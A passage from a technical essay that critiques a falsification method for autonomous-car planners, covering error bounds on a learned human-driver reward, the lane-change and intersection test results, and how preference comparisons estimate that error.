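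An engineer who tests the plan by changing the learned weights slightly will see much smaller movements. Suppose the weight on closeness is wrong by 0.01. The closeness feature, summed over the horizon, never exceeds 1, and it changes by 0.2 when the orange car moves one metre. The error in the reward then has a slope of 0.002 per metre. The driver's optimum moves by a distance d, where the slope of the learned reward, λd, balances the slope of the error. With λ at 0.1, d is 0.02 metres.

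An error bound that covers the same mistake has to be about 0.01. That bound allows a displacement of 0.63 metres, more than thirty times the driver's actual displacement of two centimetres. If the weight error falls to 0.005, the actual displacement halves to one centimetre, but the displacement allowed by the bound falls only to 0.45 metres.

The difference arises because a small change in weights produces an error that is small and changes gradually, whereas δ limits only the error's size. To move the optimum a whole metre in this example, the error has to rise by 0.05 over that metre, and the definition of δ allows this.

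A result from optimisation theory supports the focus on slope. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2012), in *Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential*, study how the minimum of a function moves when the function is tilted by adding a linear term. If the function grows quadratically around its minimum, and keeps doing so under small tilts, the minimum moves at most in proportion to the tilt. Applied to the negative of the driver's reward, their bound is the slope of the tilt divided by λ, as in the weight example.

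Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, extend the result that a function's minimum moves in proportion to an added error, so that it covers any error with a bounded slope. They also prove the converse, that the minimum can move in proportion to such errors only if the function grows at least quadratically around it.

These results apply only to one peak and its neighbourhood, so they don't rule out a reversal when two manoeuvres score almost the same. If yielding scores 0.03 higher than going, and the closeness feature differs by 1 between the two manoeuvres, a change of slightly more than 0.03 in that feature's weight can reverse the driver's choice.

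### Rewards that no driver has

The second half of the theorem's proof relies on a driver who likes one exact sequence of steering and acceleration more than the model predicts, and every other sequence less. If she braked slightly harder at one step, her reward would drop by about 2δ. Real drivers are unlikely to have preferences like this.

Suppose, then, that engineers admit only a narrower class of rewards, which they consider realistic. The first half of the proof still holds, because it works for any reward within the error bound. Every response that a realistic driver chooses is therefore still in the near-optimal set. But the set may now contain responses that no realistic driver would choose. The consequences differ for the two verdicts:

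- If a proof shows that nothing in the near-optimal set causes a collision, the plan is also safe for the narrower class. The proof has to cover the whole set, so a search that merely found no collision does not count.
- If the search finds a collision, the counterexample may be spurious. For the narrower class, the flip threshold is at least as high as the formula gives, and it may be much higher.

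Smoothness alone does not usefully narrow the class. If R_H is smooth, a narrow, smooth bump around the chosen response can replace the spike in the constructed reward and stay within the error bound. Only a limit on how steep the error can be excludes such bumps.

If the error can change by at most s per metre, it can differ by at most sD between the predicted response and a collision D metres away. The collision can occur only if this difference makes up for the whole reward gap. In the example with λ at 0.1 and a clearance of one metre, the gap is 0.05. If the error changes by less than 0.05 per metre, the collision that appears once δ exceeds 0.025 is spurious.

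Near ties mostly pass this test. If yielding and going end up 15 metres apart, an error in the reward that grows by 0.002 per metre is enough to close a gap of 0.03 between them. Counterexamples in which the driver performs a different manoeuvre are therefore more credible than those in which she performs the predicted one slightly out of place, at least for engineers who think that errors in the reward are gradual.

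Another way to narrow the class is to keep the model's five features and let only their weights vary. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number does not change the driver's choice, so the weights have only four effective degrees of freedom. As long as her best response changes smoothly with the weights, the responses that are optimal for some choice of weights form a family of at most four dimensions. A plan of five steps with two controls per step has ten dimensions, so almost no response in the near-optimal set is optimal for any choice of weights.

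Engineers could test a counterexample u directly. Let Φ(u) stand for its five features summed over the horizon. They would need new weights w′ that satisfy

w′ · Φ(u) ≥ w′ · Φ(v) for every alternative response v

Each condition is linear in the weights, so a standard linear program can check thousands of alternatives at once. If no weights in the permitted range satisfy even these conditions, the counterexample is spurious for this list of features. Sadigh and colleagues do not apply this test, which leaves out much of the error that δ was meant to cover. An engineer who dismisses a collision because the five features can't explain it has assumed that the list is complete and the formula has the right shape.

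A driver may also make a near-optimal choice without having an odd reward function. Gan and colleagues make no assumption about why the follower does not choose her best response. The leader may be wrong about her payoffs, or she may misjudge the leader's strategy or fail to work out the best reply. In the lane change, the orange driver could go ahead even if the learned reward is exactly right, because yielding is only 0.03 better and she did not think for long.

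The two kinds of error add up. If the true reward is within δ of the learned one and the driver accepts any response within ε of her own best, the chain of inequalities from the proof gives

R_H(u) > M − 2δ − ε

A plan with a reward gap of 0.03 can then fail even when δ is only 0.010, as long as ε is above 0.010. So a counterexample that is spurious for careful drivers with realistic rewards may be quite possible for careless ones.

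### When an unsafe verdict reverses

Increasing δ can never turn an unsafe verdict into a safe one, because the near-optimal set only grows and still contains the response that leads to a collision. If better measurements justify a smaller bound δ, the verdict can change from unsafe to safe.

An unsafe verdict means only that some driver within the bound would cause a collision. Sadigh and colleagues claim more when they write that any driver model at least 0.11 away from R_H violates safety in the lane change. But the resentful driver in the earlier table has a δ of 50 and still brakes as predicted.

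An error in the learned reward can also produce a false prediction of a collision. If we swap the two scores, going ahead has a learned reward of 1.00 and yielding has 0.97, so the model predicts a crash. But a driver whose true reward differs from the learned one by slightly more than 0.015 may yield. This threshold is half the gap between the learned rewards of the predicted response and the best safe one. A collision is certain only if every response in the near-optimal set leads to one.

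Correcting R_H can change the white car's plan, which can reverse the verdict in either direction. The search holds u_R fixed, but a white car with a corrected model would plan again and might wait for a larger gap or take a smaller one. Replanning with the original model can also prevent a collision, but the search leaves this out because it commits the white car to its plan for the whole horizon.

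## Two simulated tests: a lane change and an intersection

Sadigh and colleagues ran their search on two simulated scenes. In one, the white car changes lanes in front of the orange car. In the other, it crosses an intersection that the orange car is also approaching. The orange car's driver is simulated too, and first does exactly what R_H predicts, then what the search returns for a given δ.

### The simulator and the solver

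Each car has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v. At every step it receives a steering input u₁ and an acceleration u₂, and its state changes over a short interval dt:

- next x = x + dt · v · cos θ
- next y = y + dt · v · sin θ
- next θ = θ + dt · v · u₁
- next v = v + dt · (u₂ − αv)

The constant α stands for friction. The model treats each car as a point mass, without tyres or a body. For a given steering input, a car follows the same circle at any speed, so its sideways acceleration at 30 m/s is nine times that at 10 m/s, and the model doesn't include skidding. Unless the study also limited the controls, the search could return a swerve that no real car could perform.

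The equations represent each car as a point, with no length or width, so they also cannot show when two cars touch. Only the reward's Gaussian bump around the other car depends on how close the cars are, and it fades smoothly, with no edge to mark contact. Sadigh and colleagues count a negative total reward R_R for the white car as a collision.

They solved the search problem with Ipopt, a package for nonlinear optimisation, which averaged 0.25 seconds per search on a 2.3 GHz processor. At that speed one computer could run more than 14,000 searches an hour, enough to try thousands of start positions and speeds, but the study shows only one start position per scene. The text does not give the horizon length, the numerical start states or the weights in either reward, so nobody could reproduce the thresholds from it alone.

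### Results

Both manoeuvres are safe if the orange driver follows R_H, but they end in a collision once δ is large enough. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the thresholds.

| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows R_H | No collision | No collision |
| Smaller error | Riskier manoeuvre at δ = 0.025 | Cars get closer at δ = 0.015 |
| Larger error | Collision at δ = 0.15 | Collision at δ = 0.05 |
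| δ at which R_R turns negative | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Reward gap (twice that δ) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Density of the colliding trajectory, relative to the likeliest one | 80% | 95% |

The intersection tolerates less than a quarter of the error that the lane change does. Sadigh and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the two paths cross, so the orange driver only has to arrive a little earlier or later than predicted to cause a collision. If she is driving near the speed limit, the squared penalty on speed barely changes when she speeds up or slows down slightly.

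The comparison also assumes that R_H has the same terms in both scenes, but designers do not always ensure this. In *world.py*, a public simulator file from another project with similar driver features, the driver's reward counts each road edge twice at an intersection and once in a simple highway scene.

Sadigh and colleagues estimated δ at 0.1 after asking a person to compare trajectories. With that value, the lane change passes the check and the intersection fails it.

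### Whether 0.11 is a small error

The densities in the table are correct only if the study kept the scale that came out of the fit. Sadigh's dissertation does not make clear whether it did. Its chapter on the two tests refers back to maximum likelihood fitting as a way to learn R_H, and such a fit determines the scale. In the preceding chapter, Sadigh learns rewards from people's comparisons of trajectories and confines the weights to a ball of radius one, reasoning that rescaling them does not change which trajectory a person prefers. Since the tests combine a fitted R_H with an error estimated from comparisons, either scale is possible.

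Whether the study scaled the weights to length one before measuring its thresholds could greatly change how likely the colliding trajectories are under the model. The five weights in *world.py* are 1, −50, 10, 10 and −60, the last for closeness to other cars. A companion file, *irl.py*, starts from the same weights and adjusts them to make recorded driving more probable. Scaling the weights to length one divides them by about 79. If the study did this before measuring its thresholds, the reward gaps on the fitted scale would be about 17 for the lane change and 4 for the intersection, instead of 0.22 and 0.05. The colliding trajectory would then have less than a ten-millionth of the probability density of the most likely one in the lane change, and about 2 per cent at the intersection.

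These weights have no connection to the two tests. But without the scale, a threshold of 0.11 could correspond to a response nearly as likely as the predicted one, or to one that is almost impossible under the model.

### The sign of the car's reward

The thresholds also depend on where R_R crosses zero. Zero marks a collision only if the designers balanced the terms of R_R that way. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step would move the crossing point without changing any trajectory. In a merging scene in *world.py*, the merging car loses reward at every step for its distance from a goal ahead, so its total could be negative before it comes near another car.

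A good score does not rule out a collision. In experiments with a related planner, Sadigh found that a car maximising its usual reward sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car and even hit it.

*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain learned components, avoids this problem. Its searches can use the numerical score of a temporal-logic specification, and the sign of that score gives the verdict directly. Sadigh's dissertation explains such scores in detail, so the two tests could have used one.

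The individual trajectories are better evidence than the crossing points because the collisions they show do not depend on what a reward of zero means. Sadigh and colleagues show the cars colliding at 0.15 in the lane change and 0.05 at the intersection.

### Bumps in the curve

As δ increases, the near-optimal set can only grow, so the worst R_R in it can only fall or stay the same. In the intersection test, however, the curve of R_R against δ rises in places. If the search returns an R_R of 0.10 at δ = 0.020 and 0.15 at δ = 0.022, for example, the second search must have missed the response that scored 0.10, which is still in the set. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that the solver got stuck in local optima, which seems the most likely explanation.

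If the search can miss a bad response at one δ, it can also miss a collision at a lower δ, so 0.025 is an upper estimate of the true threshold.

The same applies to the 0.11 in the lane change, even though Sadigh and colleagues mention no bumps there. A solver that follows the same local optimum as δ grows will produce a smooth curve, but the result can still be wrong. Suppose that in the earlier near tie, where the learned reward is 1.00 for yielding and 0.97 for going ahead into a collision, anything in between scores 0.80. The true flip threshold is still 0.015, but a search that starts from yielding and never leaves the near-optimal set cannot cross the intermediate options until δ exceeds 0.10. Ipopt may step outside the set while searching, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the other manoeuvre.

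The reported thresholds could be too low only if the solver also underestimated M, the learned reward of the driver's best response. An M that is 0.02 too low shifts the whole curve left by 0.01. The shift causes no bumps, so it can't be detected from the curve.

Repeating each search from a hundred different starting points would take about 25 seconds. This would be especially worthwhile for the lane change, which passes at the estimated δ of 0.1 by a margin of only 0.01.

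### What the thresholds imply about drivers

As the resentful driver showed, Sadigh and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the lane change is unsafe for "any" driver model at least 0.11 away from R_H. The tests also don't establish that the lane change is safe for every driver model within 0.11, because a local solver covers only part of the near-optimal set.

If the solver found M correctly, the results still support a weaker claim. At least one response that ends in a collision has a learned reward less than 0.30 below the best in the simulated lane change, and less than 0.10 below the best at the intersection. Each figure is twice the δ at which the study shows a collision in that test.

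### A plan that never changes

The search leaves out replanning, which matters less if the horizon is short. Sadigh uses five steps in the chapter on comparing trajectories, and *world.py* advances 0.1 seconds per step. If the tests used both settings, the horizon would be half a second. In that time, an orange driver who accelerates 3 m/s² harder than predicted travels about 0.4 metres farther than predicted. Unless she also steered, the cars would have to be almost touching already for her to cause a collision, and replanning could do little to prevent it.

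Over three seconds, the same driver gains 13.5 metres, and the white car could revise its plan 29 times, so many of the collisions that a fixed-plan search finds over that period might never happen.

Replanning doesn't always help, though. If the orange driver holds her speed, the model may predict at each step that she is about to brake, and the white car may keep moving over. Each plan can avoid a collision over its own five steps and still leave the white car where no later plan is safe. To find failures like this, the search would have to choose the driver's controls step by step while the planner responds. Every trial run would then repeat the planner's nested optimisation many times, so the search would take much longer than those in the study.

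### Later work

A literature search found no replication of the two tests and no work that applies the method to another planner, to several human drivers or to a car that replans. The search was too brief to establish that no such work exists.

More computing time alone would not extend the method to several drivers, because M is the highest learned reward that one driver can get while everything else stays fixed. With two human drivers, each one's best choice depends on what the other does, so there is no single M to compare a response with.

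Other falsification studies mostly change the scene. One experiment with *VERIFAI* rearranged a disabled car and traffic cones until an autonomous car's controller failed to get around them properly. Another simulated variations on a real accident, in which a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight through an intersection. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) looks for ways to place three round obstacles on a winding track so that a trained controller crashes.

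*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) describes a method closer to what a test with replanning would need. An adversarial agent repeatedly runs the car's controller in simulation and earns a high reward for scenarios in which the car violates its specification. Because the controller runs inside the simulation, it can respond to what the agent does. The method can also use prior knowledge to limit how far the scenarios vary. The near-optimal set could serve as that limit and would keep the agent from generating drivers who crash on purpose.

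A different approach is to bound the driver's behaviour without modelling her reward. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (2019) fits a precise description of what drivers do in each state to real-world examples, then uses falsification to generate actions that a human would not take. Its case study is a human-driven car approaching a signalised intersection. Such a bound has no reward scale, so it avoids the uncertainty about what 0.11 means, but a description fitted to ordinary driving may leave out the rare actions that cause crashes. The bound also lets engineers compute the set of starting conditions from which a driver's action could lead to a collision, whereas the two tests each examined only one starting position.

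## Measuring the error by asking people to compare trajectories

An engineer needs to know how large δ is for real drivers before using the flip thresholds from the two simulated tests (about 0.11 for the lane change and 0.025 for the intersection). Sadigh and colleagues estimate δ with comparison queries, in which they show a person two trajectories and ask which one she prefers.

### What one answer reveals

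Let e(ξ) be the error on a trajectory ξ, meaning its true reward minus its learned reward. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, A must have the higher true reward:

R_H(A) + e(A) > R_H(B) + e(B)

Rearranging gives

e(A) − e(B) > R_H(B) − R_H(A)

Call the left side χ (chi) and the right side r. The learned reward gives r, which is B's predicted advantage over A. The difference between the two errors, χ, is unknown. If she prefers B instead, χ is less than r. (Sadigh and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign, but their derivation uses this one.)

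Suppose A is braking, with a learned reward of −1.00, and B is holding speed, with −1.02, so r is −0.02. If she prefers to hold her speed, χ is below −0.02, so the learned reward is wrong about the difference between the two by more than 0.02. If she prefers to brake, χ is above −0.02, which is consistent with an error of zero but also with an error of +5. A single answer therefore establishes a minimum size for the error only if it contradicts the model.

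The safety check can use χ directly, because the weaker condition on differences requires |χ| to be at most 2δ. However, the resentful driver's 50 units drop out of χ only if both trajectories in a pair are responses to the same merge, and Sadigh and colleagues do not describe how they chose their pairs.

### From answers to a distribution

No single answer gives the size of χ, so the method estimates how χ is distributed over many pairs. It sorts the M answers by r and marks each one + if the person preferred A and − if they preferred B. Let p_i be the probability that χ is less than r_i, which cannot decrease as r increases. The method then finds the non-decreasing sequence of p_i that maximises the probability of the recorded answers, which is the product of (1 − p_i) over the + answers and p_i over the − answers.

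Here are six invented answers:

| r | Answer | Best p for this answer alone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | + | 0 | 0 |
| −0.15 | + | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | − | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.05 | + | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.15 | − | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | − | 1 | 1 |

The best-fitting p for a single answer is 0 if the answer is + and 1 if it is −. Those values would make the third value higher than the fourth, which breaks the order, so the two have to share one value, q. The probability of one + and one − is then (1 − q)q, which is highest at q = 1/2. In general, the best shared value is the proportion of − answers in the group. If pooling creates a new conflict with the next neighbour, the group grows to include it. For example, the answers +, −, +, + give the estimates 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

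A drawing gives the same result. A path starts at the origin and moves one step right for each + and one step up for each −. The six answers take it through (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2) to (3, 3). A string stretched tightly along the underside of this path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then diagonally to (3, 1), then straight up to (3, 3). On each straight piece, the estimate is the upward distance divided by the sum of the upward and rightward distances, which gives 0, 1/2 and 1. The string is the lower part of the path's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the path. Sadigh and colleagues prove that the corners of this hull mark exactly where the best groups begin and end. Finding the hull takes time proportional to M, so the initial sort, which takes time proportional to M log M, dominates the running time.

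This estimate puts χ between −0.15 and 0.15 for every pair. An engineer who relied on it would set 2δ to 0.15 and pass the lane change based on six answers. But even if χ were below −0.15 in 30 per cent of pairs and above 0.15 in another 30 per cent, the same four outer answers would still occur at least 24 per cent of the time.

### A hundred answers and two verdicts

Sadigh and colleagues used 100 answers to estimate the error bound δ at 0.1. With this bound, the lane change passes and the intersection fails. The intersection's threshold is only a quarter of the estimated bound, so it would still fail if the estimate were moderately wrong. The lane change passes by only 0.01, so an estimate 10 per cent higher would have left no margin.

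It is unclear from the study how much confidence the value of δ = 0.1 deserves. Sadigh and colleagues choose 2δ so that |χ| exceeds it with a probability below ε. They call ε the tolerated error and 1 − ε the confidence level, but they report the experiment with a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", and Sadigh uses the same wording in her thesis. As many as 26 per cent of pairs may have errors that differ by more than 0.2 if 0.74 is the confidence level, or as many as 74 per cent if it is the tolerated error. The 26 per cent reading seems more likely, since researchers would be unlikely to choose a bound that three in four pairs could exceed, but even then the value is a weak basis for a claim about collisions.

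These percentages determine how often the person disagrees with the model's ranking. When the model scores one trajectory 0.2 higher than the other, she disagrees only if χ exceeds 0.2 in the direction that favours the lower-scored trajectory. If χ is equally likely to favour either trajectory, that happens half as often as |χ| exceeds 0.2. So in every 100 pairs with a predicted gap of 0.2, 26 per cent corresponds to 13 disagreements and 74 per cent to 37, not far from the 50 expected if she chose at random.

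A slightly higher confidence level would have reversed the lane-change verdict. Sadigh and colleagues also fit a normal curve to the answers but do not give its parameters. If the curve is centred on zero and |χ| stays below 0.2 in 74 per cent of pairs, its standard deviation is about 0.18. The lane change then passes at confidence levels up to about 78 per cent but fails at 80 per cent, where δ is 0.114. At 95 per cent, δ is about 0.17. The intersection would pass only below about 22 per cent.

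A hundred answers are too few to settle differences this small. Statisticians have long studied this estimator in work on "current status" data. *Confidence intervals for the current status model* (Groeneboom and Hendrickx, 2016) describes an inspector who checks each component once, at some time T, and learns only whether it has already failed. Here r corresponds to the inspection time and χ to the unseen failure time. *Confidence intervals for multiple isotonic regression and other monotone models* (2020) treats the pooled solution as well known.

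Because every observation is a yes or a no, the estimate improves only with the cube root of the number of answers. Halving its error takes eight times as many answers, whereas an ordinary average would need four times as many. Groeneboom and Hendrickx give a formula for the limiting error. If the true probability that χ is below 0.2 is 0.87, which leaves the 13 per cent from above, and the tested gaps are as densely spread around 0.2 as the errors, then the 95 per cent margin with 100 answers is roughly 0.17 either way. With that margin, the 13 per cent could be close to zero or as high as 30. Resampling the answers, a common way to estimate such margins, does not work for this estimator. Smoothing the estimate helps somewhat. Fitting a normal curve would need fewer answers still, but only if the errors follow that curve far from its centre, where the data are thinnest.

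### Typical pairs and the pair that matters

The theorem guarantees that the near-optimal set contains the driver's choice only if the error bound holds for every response she could make. Even if the error distribution were estimated perfectly, a quantile would let a stated share of pairs exceed the bound. If 1 per cent of trajectories exceed it, independently of one another, the chance that none of 1,000 does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. If 26 per cent of pairs exceed it, the chance that none of ten independent pairs does is about 5 per cent.

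Errors on similar trajectories tend to be similar, so 1,000 neighbouring trajectories do not give 1,000 separate chances of an exception. But the exceptions don't occur at random either. The white car's prediction b is the response with the highest learned reward, so the model is more likely to have overvalued it. The driver picks the response with the highest true reward, which the model is more likely to have undervalued. The verdict therefore depends on two responses whose errors tend to have opposite signs.

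A rough calculation shows how much this selection can matter. If χ again follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.18, the error on a single trajectory has a standard deviation of about 0.13. If 1,000 colliding responses all score 0.30 below b, a check with δ at 0.1 excludes them all, because it only includes responses that score at most 0.20 below b. The chance that the driver prefers any particular one of them to b is under 5 per cent. But if the errors on single trajectories are independent, the chance that she prefers at least one of the 1,000 to b is about 80 per cent.

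Research on learned rewards for language models and robots has found the same effect. A policy trained on a learned reward drifts towards whatever the reward overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an error that is rare in a system's ordinary output can become common once an optimiser favours high scores. In best-of-n selection, for example, a system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1 per cent of outputs are bad but receive the top score, the output selected from 100 is bad 63 per cent of the time. Wahi also warns against assuming that more optimisation always does more harm, since an optimiser can move a long way in directions where the score is accurate.

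Comparing random pairs of driving trajectories could make the learned model look more accurate than it is. If most pairs set ordinary driving against a swerve off the road, the person and the model will nearly always agree, even if the model misjudges close merges. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar problem with a robot. A learned visual reward separates successful attempts from failed ones well, mainly because most failures make little progress and score low. But picking up the wrong object looks like progress and scores far above the average attempt. Training on this reward increases both successes and wrong-object failures, while the usual checks show no problem.

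More data cannot remove the effect in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower limit on the reward that a learner loses by relying on an imperfect reward model. For every learner, some true reward forces a loss of the order of

√(Cε) + R_max · √(C log|F| / N)

Here C measures how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour, ε is the error of the best available reward model, R_max is the largest reward, |F| is the number of candidate models and N is the number of data points. Only the right-hand term shrinks as N grows, and poor coverage magnifies the left-hand term. The result concerns the loss of reward, not collisions, but it shows why a small ε is not very reassuring when the data hardly cover near misses.

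According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), wrongly scoring an output below the initial average usually does no harm during training unless that output was the best one, because outputs scored that low generally don't gain probability. In a model of another driver, the same error is dangerous. If the model undervalues a collision, the collision drops out of the near-optimal set and the check never examines it, although the driver may still choose it.

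The natural remedy is to collect comparisons that cover the responses a system is likely to produce after optimisation. This is the recommendation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory. For the lane change, it would mean asking people to compare b with other responses to the same merge, especially those that pass close to the white car. Covering every response isn't feasible, though, because even with only three settings for each of ten controls, the driver has 59,049 possible responses.

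### Noise, shared errors and symmetry

The estimator depends on several assumptions about the answers, including Sadigh's assumption that people are "not noisy" and always have a definite preference. If a person presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, she contradicts the model in at least 5 per cent of pairs, even when the predicted gap is very large. The estimated share of pairs beyond the bound is then always at least 10 per cent, so no δ reaches 95 per cent confidence. This makes the check stricter than it needs to be, which is safer than making it too lenient.

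The assumption also conflicts with the model that produced R_H. In that model, a noisily rational person choosing between two trajectories picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 45 per cent for a gap of 0.2 on the scale of the fit. Even if R_H were exactly right, the estimator would count this inconsistency as error in the reward and give an estimate that |χ| exceeds 0.2 in 90 per cent of pairs.

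Independence is harder to defend. Some reward errors are independent from one occasion to the next, and those average out. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random noise with an average of zero leaves the direction of a standard training update correct on average and only makes it less precise. A mistake in a learned reward does not average out with repetition, because the same trajectory gets the same wrong score every time. The randomness in χ can therefore come only from the choice of pairs.

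The estimator also assumes that errors follow the same distribution for all pairs, regardless of their predicted gap or what they show. Suppose one in 20 pairs with a predicted gap of 0.2 involves a near miss, and the model ranks all of those wrongly and all the others correctly. The person would disagree with the model 5 per cent of the time, which translates into a confidence level of 90 per cent. That is well above the study's 74 per cent, even though the model is always wrong about near misses.

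Sadigh and colleagues assume that the error on a single trajectory is symmetric so that they can recover its distribution from χ. They need this assumption because the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is always symmetric, so χ doesn't show whether the errors themselves lean to one side. If the error is symmetric, the moment generating function, M(t) = E[exp(tX)], of χ is the square of the one for the error, and taking its square root recovers the error's distribution. The safety check uses χ directly, so it doesn't need this step.

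The choice of which trajectory to call A is arbitrary, and swapping the labels turns a + at r into a − at −r. The engineer can use this symmetry to enter each answer both ways. Otherwise, the estimate depends on the labelling.

### What people prefer and how they drive

These comparisons measure what a person says she prefers, but collisions depend on how she actually drives. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ but regard stated preferences as a reasonable estimate for falsification. They do not defend this view further, and a study they cite gives some reason to doubt it.

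Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the recordings. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four tasks. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, although the difference was significant on only two of the tasks individually.

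The students believed they were choosing their own style. Their preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, but the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style. On each task, between 46 and 67 per cent of them failed to identify their own driving. Asking "which of these would you do?" instead of "which do you prefer?" might therefore not help much.

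If the orange driver's answers are also more defensive than her driving, the comparisons will make the white car's prediction look more accurate than it is. She will say she prefers braking, as the model predicts, but hold her speed on the road. This error does not widen the distribution of χ, because her answers match the model's predictions.

The evidence from Basu and colleagues is limited because they tested a small group in a simulator without motion, offered only a few driving styles, and asked about being driven rather than about comparing another car's trajectories. Their result also varied by task. On one of the four tasks, several students drove more defensively than the car meant to be defensive, and some found their own driving too cautious. Other research suggests a closer match between people's preferences and their driving. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas,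 Camps and Lemercier, 2023) reports that earlier studies agree that a car that imitates its user's style improves the experience, though the benefit may depend on trust and on conditions such as the weather. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which people who trust the technology wanted a car about as aggressive as themselves.

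Collisions are a separate problem, because a person who can see that one trajectory ends in a crash will almost certainly choose the other. On the road, a driver who holds her speed doesn't know that a crash will follow. The person's choice would therefore show that they dislike crashing, but not whether they would brake in time.

The 100 answers also describe only one person. In a different experiment in her thesis, Sadigh used comparisons to learn the reward weights of individual users, and most users' weights were very similar. She attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. Comparisons of simple animated trajectories may hide differences between drivers that would matter in traffic.

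### Error bounds with a guarantee

Newer methods use conformal prediction, which sets aside some calibration data, measures how far a model's predictions miss on them, and widens future predictions accordingly. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, the widened predictions are right at the chosen rate, whatever the distribution of the errors. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) applies this to preference data and calculates how the actual miss rate varies with the calibration sample. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 5 per cent misses, the actual rate will usually lie between about 2 and 10 per cent. The guarantee is sound for the next random pair, but it is an average over pairs.

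Choosing the queries deliberately, for instance by asking more about near misses, would normally invalidate such a guarantee, because the sample would no longer represent the cases it is meant to describe. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) addresses this for a related problem, a learned function that scores how safe each state of a system is. Its error bound holds with high probability on unseen states even though an adaptive process picked the samples. Nobody appears to have tried this with driver comparisons, and the bound still allows large errors in some states.

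Recorded driving avoids several of these problems. Suppose engineers record 99 drivers, each responding once to a merge, and calculate how far the learned reward of each driver's response falls short of the highest possible, M. If the next driver and merge come from the same population, the chance that her shortfall exceeds the largest of the 99 is at most 1 in 100. The set of responses whose learned reward is within that largest shortfall of M, instead of within 2δ, therefore contains her response with at least 99 per cent probability. This guarantee doesn't require her to be consistent, know her own style or maximise anything. Because it concerns the response she actually makes, it already accounts for her picking the exceptions.

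This approach makes the set much larger. If drivers behaved like the noisily rational model with ten controls, the largest of 99 shortfalls would be around 12 on the scale of the fit, compared with the 0.22 that the lane change can tolerate. A 1 per cent chance of falling outside the set at each merge is also far too high for a car that merges many times a day. Reducing that chance to one in a million by the same argument would take about a million recorded merges.

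## Where errors in a learned driver reward come from

If δ is too large for a lane change to pass, engineers have to reduce the error, and how they do that depends on its cause. They may have fitted the reward to too few recordings, left out something drivers care about, or recorded people who drive differently from the one in the orange car. Their model of how people turn preferences into actions may also be wrong. Collecting more recordings helps only if they had too few.

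### How accurate the weights have to be

Suppose for now that the five features are right and only the weights are wrong. Let w be the learned weights, w† the true ones and Φ(ξ) the five features of a trajectory ξ, summed over the horizon. The error on that trajectory is (w − w†) · Φ(ξ), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|R_H(ξ) − R_H†(ξ)| ≤ ‖w − w†‖ · ‖Φ(ξ)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so δ is at most the weight error multiplied by the length of the longest feature vector. If that length is 5, the weight error must be at most 0.005 to guarantee that δ stays within the intersection test's threshold of 0.025. For the lane change, where the threshold is 0.11, the weight error can be up to 0.022. An error of 0.005 is 0.5 per cent of the weight vector's length if the weights are scaled to length one, but only 0.006 per cent if the vector is as long as the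 one in *world.py*, about 79.

A weight error this small is sufficient but not necessary. The error on a trajectory reaches the limit only if the weight error points along the longest feature vector or directly away from it. If only the closeness weight is wrong, and the summed closeness feature never exceeds 1, that weight can be off by 0.025. The verdict also depends only on differences between responses to the same merge. If the difference between any two responses' feature vectors has length at most 1, the weaker condition on differences allows a weight error of 0.05, ten times the original figure. Some errors also increase the driver's preference for the safe response.

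### Data, features and drivers

When there are few recordings, chance affects the fit. If drivers are noisily rational and the features are right, the typical error in a single weight, taken alone, is about 1/(σ√n), where n is the number of recorded trajectories and σ is the standard deviation of the feature among the responses the model predicts. If σ is 0.5, reducing the error to 0.005 takes 160,000 trajectories. If most recordings come from quiet roads, where closeness to other cars hardly varies, σ for that feature might be 0.05, and the same precision would take 16 million trajectories. Engineers would therefore do better to record more merges, where closeness varies more, than to record more hours of the same driving.

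If the reward formula leaves out a feature that matters to drivers, the limit on δ gains a term that more recordings don't remove. For example, a driver with a sleeping child in the back may dislike hard braking. If the formula has no feature for this, fitting it will attribute her gentle braking to something else, such as a lower weight on closeness. If the missing preference can change a trajectory's reward by up to 0.5, the limit rises by 0.5, twenty times the intersection's threshold.

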